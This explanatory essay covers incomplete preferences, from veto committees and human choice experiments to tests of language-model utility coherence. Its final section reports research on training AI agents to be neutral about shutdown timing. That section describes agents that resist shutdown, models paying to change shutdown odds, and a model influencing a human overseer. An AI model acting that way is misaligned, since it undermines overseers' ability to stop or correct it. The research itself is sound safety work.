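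### Reopening the deal

By Tuesday, Alice wants to renegotiate. If she and Bob can pay each other, this may do no harm. The 14 units on Wednesday are worth 12.6 to Bob, so he would accept the 10 now if Alice also gave him 2.8. That would leave her with 7.2, more than the 7 she expects from waiting. Both would do better than under the original plan, which was wasteful.

Once any further change to a plan would hurt some member, a group that changes its plans only by mutual consent will keep to it. The plan is at risk when some members can force a change on the others or leave the group.

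Millner and Heal illustrated a forced change with 60-year-old twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. If the planner then gives them equal weight again, it takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Had Bertha expected this, she would have had less reason to save. Millner and Heal thought most people would find this transfer unfair, and that the planner should divide the money once and not redistribute it later. That works for money, but not for a benefit that Ada and Bertha have to consume together.

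A group's plan is harder to keep in place when its members change. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation finds oil that will last for generations, and the citizens alive at any time vote on how much to extract. Later citizens never agreed to the first generation's plan, so they will probably give their own opinions full weight and make a new one.

A member may also want to leave because an agreement has gone against them. For example, Critch's agent may end up giving almost no weight to a principal whose forecasts have failed, who then has little to lose by withdrawing. The others could guarantee everyone a minimum weight, but the agent would have to give up some of the bets that made the agreement attractive.

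### What makes a promise hold?

Alice and Bob's bet protects them from the ticket seller only if the loser pays. If the ball is red, Bob owes Alice $8 and gains nothing by paying. They could each deposit $8 with somebody they both trust before the draw. But suppose each can deposit only $3, and neither trusts the other to pay more than that. Alice will then have $13 if the ball is red and $7 if it is green, and she will still pay up to about 83 cents for a small extra bet that pays $1 on red. The seller can keep selling tickets to both of them at 80 cents. How much the seller can exploit them therefore depends on how well they can enforce their own deals.

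Bob may also pay because he wants to keep betting with Alice. Suppose their bets are worth $1 to him in each future period, and he loses them all if he cheats. With a discount factor of 0.9, those bets are worth $9 to him today, so he pays the $8. With Alice's factor of 0.5, they would be worth only $1, and he would keep the money. A patient member can therefore credibly promise some payments that an impatient member would not make.

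Jackson and Yariv noted that their theorem applies to a person with several motives as well as to a group, so such a person will reverse her decisions unless she can commit herself. No court can enforce a bargain between her motives, and none of them can leave. She might put her savings in an account that charges for early withdrawals, or she might just be resolute. Rabinowicz agreed that a resolute person escapes the pump but denied that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thought rationality applies to each choice separately.

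A firm can rely on written contracts and courts. Its founding documents can require more than a simple majority to change the voting rules, so a temporary majority can't easily rewrite them. Partners who lose influence can often sell their shares, and the price they can get limits how badly the others can treat them before they leave.

No court can force a strong country to keep an agreement, so states rely mostly on future dealings, deposits and reputation, and a change of government can undo all three. An agreement between states is safer if each side's benefits arrive in small steps, so that neither gains much by breaking the agreement just after the other has done its part.

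### Do vetoes last?

A veto needs much less enforcement than a promise to give one up. David, the pizza committee member who promised to let some swaps through, will want to break his promise when one of those swaps comes up. If he keeps his veto, he only has to refuse swaps he doesn't want, which he is happy to do at the time. The others can't outvote him, and if changes to the rules also need unanimity, they can't abolish his veto without his consent. The United Nations Charter protects the vetoes of the Security Council's five permanent members this way, since no amendment can take effect unless all five ratify it.

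Majority rule gives its losers less protection. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, observes that when majority preferences form a cycle, some voters can always replace whatever the group chose with something they like more. People who lose today may accept the rule because they hope to win tomorrow. If a chair or a stable majority takes everything, the losers have no such hope, so they have good reason to demand vetoes.

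A veto only works, though, if something stops the other members from going ahead anyway. Two locks with separate keys can do this without a court, but a market needs police and courts to protect everyone's property. A veto also lets an outsider block what the group wants by bribing a single member. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid deputies to do so, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the country. The veto wasn't the only cause of the partitions, but it made reform very difficult.

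A committee can also lose to rivals without making a bad trade. Suppose a group is offered a deal every year that would raise its total wealth by 2 percent but leave one member worse off. A committee that can't compensate that member refuses every time. A rival group that can enforce promises of compensation accepts, and after 35 years it is twice as rich as the committee. It can then outbid the committee for anything they both want.

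The advantage lasts only as long as the rival's agreement does. A 4 percent chance each year of a dispute that destroys half of the rival's wealth would reduce its average growth to roughly zero. The cost of arranging contracts would reduce it further.

The committee can also get many of these gains while keeping its vetoes. If a deal costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3 on the same day, Bob can pay Alice $2 for her vote, and neither has to trust the other. The committee misses the deal only if Bob's $3 arrives much later, he has nothing to pay with now, and Alice can't rely on him to pay when it arrives.

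## Do people and AI systems behave like such committees?

A veto committee has pairs of options it won't rank, even when a small bonus is added to either one. Experimenters have looked for the same pattern in people and, more recently, in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The pattern is hard to confirm because someone who declines to choose, or chooses differently each time, may have a preferential gap, but may also be indifferent, careless or unaware of a preference they do have.

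### People who decline to choose

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues, in which people compared two imaginary programmes for controlling pollution on a beach. When 104 people chose directly between the programmes, 48 percent picked a particular one. Another 170 people instead adjusted one programme until it seemed as good as the other, and only 12 percent of their answers favoured the programme that 48 percent had picked in the direct choice. Perhaps these people had no settled preference, but the results are also consistent with complete preferences that change with the method of asking.

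Later experiments used money to rule out some of the alternative explanations. An indifferent person has no reason to pay to defer a choice, since either option will do. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment that relies on this. People faced 75 decisions about lotteries and could pay to defer any of them. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid out on it. In an earlier design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, people who deferred chose a week later. Deferral there is weaker evidence of a gap in preferences, because someone who just needed time to discover their preference also had a reason to defer.

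Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), offered people real goods. One group had to choose, and the other could pay a small amount to defer. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. So some apparently irrational choices are probably guesses people make only because an experimenter requires an answer.

Cettolin and Riedl came closer to the small-improvement test in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019). Participants chose between a gamble with unknown odds and each of a series of gambles with known odds, which got slightly better at each step. They could also leave any choice to chance. Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at no more than one point in the series, yet many participants left several choices to chance. Ordinary indifference doesn't explain this, though a liking for randomization could.

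In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti let people say that they couldn't rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their rankings. About 40 percent of participants declined to rank some gambles, but they did so rarely. When participants had to choose, they showed more inconsistencies and reversals. If these indirect signs are counted, up to 98 percent of participants showed some incompleteness, but this figure is less convincing because carelessness can also cause reversals.

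People declined to rank the gambles about as often when they knew the exact probabilities as when they didn't. This suggests that the gaps in their preferences came more from uncertain tastes than from uncertain beliefs, which fits a set of utility functions better than Bewley's range of probabilities. The result doesn't show that each person has several stable utility functions, let alone that each function has a veto. A veto committee would also keep what it already had whenever a member objected to a trade, and asking people to rank two gambles on a screen doesn't test that.

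*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a stricter design. People choose one or more items from each menu, and at the end the experimenter draws one menu at random. Anyone who chose everything on it receives a random item. Anyone who chose only some of the items picks again, and loses part of a cash endowment if the new pick wasn't among the earlier ones. This gives people a financial reason to answer carefully. Choosing two items together doesn't by itself show whether the person ranks them equally or has no ranking between them, but an analyst can check how each compares with a third item, since tied items must compare with it in the same way.

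Interviews give a better idea of why people hesitate. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses a participant who had to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. One would live ten more years and had a dependent, and the other would live twenty more years and had none. The paper interprets the participant's answer as a conflict with high stakes and no clear verdict. This resembles a committee with one member who counts years and another who counts dependents, but a person who weighs both on a single scale and finds the weighing difficult might give the same answer.

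### One ranking for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models resemble expected utility maximizers more closely as they grow more capable. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the outcomes and recorded how often a model chose each one.

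The researchers then looked for a utility function that could reproduce the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility when it chooses. The statistical model predicted held-out choices better for larger language models. Among the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries were also closer to the lotteries' expected utilities. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

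A veto committee's preferences don't form cycles either, so the fall in cycles isn't evidence against gaps in preferences. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might have such gaps, and used decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness. Larger models chose the same outcome more reliably when the wording or order changed. But an indifferent agent has complete preferences without being decisive, and a committee can look decisive if someone breaks its deadlocks the same way every time.

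### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that "always pick A" was the model's way of expressing indifference, so they averaged its answers across the two orders, which gave a 50 percent preference for each outcome. Averaging improved the fit of their utility functions across many models.

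The car example would be a small-improvement test if the improvement were smaller. At $3,100, an indifferent agent should take the money, while an agent with a gap in its preferences might still answer "A". Both could switch at $10,000, so switching at that amount doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) predicts that an indifferent model will give each label half of the probability, but a model with a gap could do the same.

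A forced choice can conceal a gap in a committee's preferences, as with David and John's pizza committee. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, while John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Suppose they must choose every time they are asked, and a coin toss decides whose ranking counts.

| Question | How often they choose the first pizza |
|---|---|
| Pepperoni or mushroom? | 100% |
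| Mushroom or anchovy? | 50% |
| Pepperoni or anchovy? | 50% |

If mushroom and anchovy were tied, anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom should also prefer pepperoni to anchovy. But the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used can fit these answers, because it lets some utilities vary more than others. For example, pepperoni could have an average utility of 0.1 and the other two an average of 0. Anchovy's utility could have a standard deviation of 1, and the other two a standard deviation of 0.01. The statistical model then predicts that pepperoni is chosen over mushroom 100 percent of the time, mushroom over anchovy 50 percent and pepperoni over anchovy 54 percent. So even an excellent fit doesn't show that a language model's preferences have no gaps.

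A simple remedy is to let the models decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral, but the remaining answers were more informative. With neutral answers allowed, the correlation between one large Llama model's stated ranking and the ranking implied by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

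When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they gave few decisive answers. So forced choices hide a great deal of neutrality, but the result doesn't show what kind. "Depends" could express a gap, or just mean that the question leaves out something important. The researchers didn't add a small bonus to either side, so they couldn't tell a gap from a tie.

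### How well do the results hold up?

Newer models still fit single rankings well when researchers ask in the original way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including animals and government policy, and predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. Its title refers to a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, not to a poor fit. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, so the trend isn't limited to hypothetical questions.

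Other tests are less favourable to the idea of a single ranking. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 of these sets after checking that the order of the versions was clear. They then had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative.

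| OpenAI model | Ladders in order, without reasoning | Ladders in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Each percentage is out of 3,000 comparisons, each between a whole ladder and one alternative. Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest model wasn't the most coherent. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, but it doesn't detect gaps. If a model had a gap between an alternative and several steps of the ladder, and always answered "A" for those pairs, it would choose each of those steps exactly half the time. This would produce a flat stretch, which passes the test. Looking for flat stretches near 50 percent in the same data would be a better way to find gaps.

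In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) varied the stakes in choices about topics such as shutdown, deletion and human oversight. Of the 48 combinations of model and topic, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only five showed what Mikaelson considered meaningful coherence. A gap in a model's preferences could make it insensitive to the stakes, but so could a fixed rule that always gives the same answer.

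A model's preferences may also depend on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made these choices as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no such task. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would exchange one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

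If a model traded real goods this way, it would be easy to exploit. Suppose it valued an apple at one banana while writing news and at 2.47 bananas while writing for Reddit. A trader could sell it an apple for two bananas during the Reddit post and buy the apple back for one and a half during the news article. A committee with one member for each task would veto both trades. So a model can value goods differently in different contexts without behaving like a veto committee.

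Some studies examine how models reason about people's preferences rather than the models' own. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate numerically how much a person would value flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the judgments. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems such as matching people according to their rankings. The models more often chose a solution that didn't fit their stated aim when the rankings had gaps or ties. These results matter for AI assistants that act on someone's behalf, but a model could misjudge its user's preferences and still have complete preferences of its own.

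### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) comes closest to testing for a committee inside a language model. Seven models compared jokes, people in a runaway-car dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

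Their first test uses the same reasoning as the pizza table. Suppose a model has one ranking plus random noise that affects every item alike. If it usually picks X over Y, and picks Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it picks X over Y. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. In the dilemma, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it had a strong tendency to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

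The test doesn't rule out noise that is larger for some items than for others, a possibility that *Utility Engineering* allowed for. Chawla and colleagues also noted that they couldn't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, with each answer coming from one ranking drawn at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-back pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied widely. In the dilemma, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly the maximum of five. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five, so the highest counts are doubtful.

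A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so all three placements were factual errors. Similar errors could affect rankings on moral questions, where nobody can look up the right answer.

The researchers fitted the same mixture to human answers about the car. One ranking, with 59 percent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and a second, with 26 percent, protected doctors and executives. The answers came from a large public experiment, so the rankings may belong to different people and don't show that a single person has several.

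Chawla and colleagues call a model of this kind a "parliament of thoughts", but their parliament has no vetoes, and a single ranking drawn at random decides each question. If David and John tossed a coin to choose whose ranking decided each trade, a trader could leave them worse off. They would swap pepperoni for anchovy when the coin favoured David, then anchovy for mushroom when it favoured John, although both like mushroom less than pepperoni. To find a veto committee, researchers would have to give a model one of two options and check whether it refuses to swap it for the other, whichever one it starts with.

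Lee and colleagues study mergers of probability distributions, starting from the hypothesis that larger agents consist of interacting subagents, each with its own preferences. They suggest that finding the subagents in a neural network could help people understand and change its behaviour. But a theorem about merged distributions is not evidence that a particular model contains subagents, because a network's output can be a weighted combination of several distributions even if no part of the network corresponds to any of them.

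### Training a gap on purpose

Elliott Thornley, who argued that there are no coherence theorems, has proposed deliberately giving AI agents gaps in their preferences. Many researchers worry that a capable agent would resist shutdown because it can't pursue its goals once it is off. Several theorems support this worry, but they all assume the agent has complete preferences.

Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but lack a preference between any two of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, an agent that collects coins should prefer a coin worth 4 to a coin worth 2 if it shuts down at the same time in both cases. But it should have no preference between getting the 2 on a short trajectory and the 4 on a long one, even if either coin became more valuable.

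This isn't quite enough, because an agent could lack a preference between two lengths and still give something up to get one of them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that the condition, together with some others, implies a stronger one called Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent that satisfies a simpler version, Neutrality, never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Suppose an agent is writing a speech and can either leave its shutdown time alone or put effort into changing the odds of being shut down at different times.

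| | Leave shutdown alone | Change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 60% | 30% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score would change the odds of when it shuts down. A neutral agent wouldn't, because it would lose a point whenever shutdown came. We can picture the neutral agent as a committee with one member for each of the two possible shutdown times, who cares only about the score if shutdown comes then. Both members oppose the change, and neither favors staying on longer. If they disagree, Neutrality+ adds up their utilities without regard to how likely each shutdown time is. The agent then acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

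*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced a reward for training such agents, under the proposal's original name, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. An agent repeatedly plays the same small game, in which it moves around a grid, collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value c in run i earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory worth as much as the best long one. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, choosing the same length again in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best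 policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

The 2024 experiments used simple agents trained on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks and tested them on 200 new grids. They measured how randomly each agent chose a length, on a scale where 0 means it always picks the same length and 1 means it picks two lengths equally often. Ordinary agents scored 0, and agents with the new reward scored about 0.75. The agents with the new reward also collected 74 percent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from memorizing the training grids.

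*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this measures performance relative to the chosen length. An agent that shuts down early with a coin worth 2 gets the maximum score even if it could have stayed on and collected 4, so the measure might not suit someone who wants as many coins as possible.

The same method works on small language models. A later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two of them on 2,048 prompts about office tasks. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for both a short and a long trajectory. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts about new tasks, and on another 500 where the models could give something up to change the odds of shutdown, as in the speech example.

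| Model | Chance of choosing the longer trajectory, before and after | Chance of paying to change the odds, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5%, then 48.7% | 62.0%, then 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.9%, then 50.2% | 41.8%, then 22.7% |

The first result is unusually clear evidence of a gap. The models chose between the lengths almost evenly on nearly every prompt, even though the difference between the scores varied. An indifferent model would have followed the higher score. General noise can't explain the result either, because when the options had the same length, the models almost never chose the worse one. But the gap exists because the researchers rewarded it, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces gaps.

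The second result matters more for shutdown, because the training prompts didn't involve changing the odds. After training, each model was more likely to pay than not on less than 1 percent of prompts. Still, a model that pays 23 or 30 percent of the time doesn't satisfy Neutrality, which requires it never to pay. In an earlier experiment, training a smaller Llama model reduced how often it influenced a human overseer from 91 to 47 percent. The 47 percent figure alone is weak evidence, since a model choosing between the two options at random would influence the overseer about 50 percent of the time.

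Further tests checked whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen favoured changing the odds of shutdown when this improved its score at every length, and was nearly indifferent when its score was unaffected. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it had apparently learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, rather than only when doing so would lower its score. That reluctance may be harmless in a speechwriter, but an agent that won't postpone its shutdown even when this improves its work at every length isn't neutral in Thornley's sense.

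Thornley thinks this kind of gap may be easier to train reliably than good values, because developers can easily observe how long an agent runs and reward it accurately. Cullen and colleagues accept that training such gaps might be just as hard, in which case they would be a poor safeguard against an agent with bad values.

The gap also has to last. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out that the proposal needs an agent that stays willing to shut down over time, and trammelling could narrow its gaps during a long series of choices. The language models made only one choice per prompt, so the results don't show whether a model halfway through a long trajectory it had picked at random would give something up to finish it.
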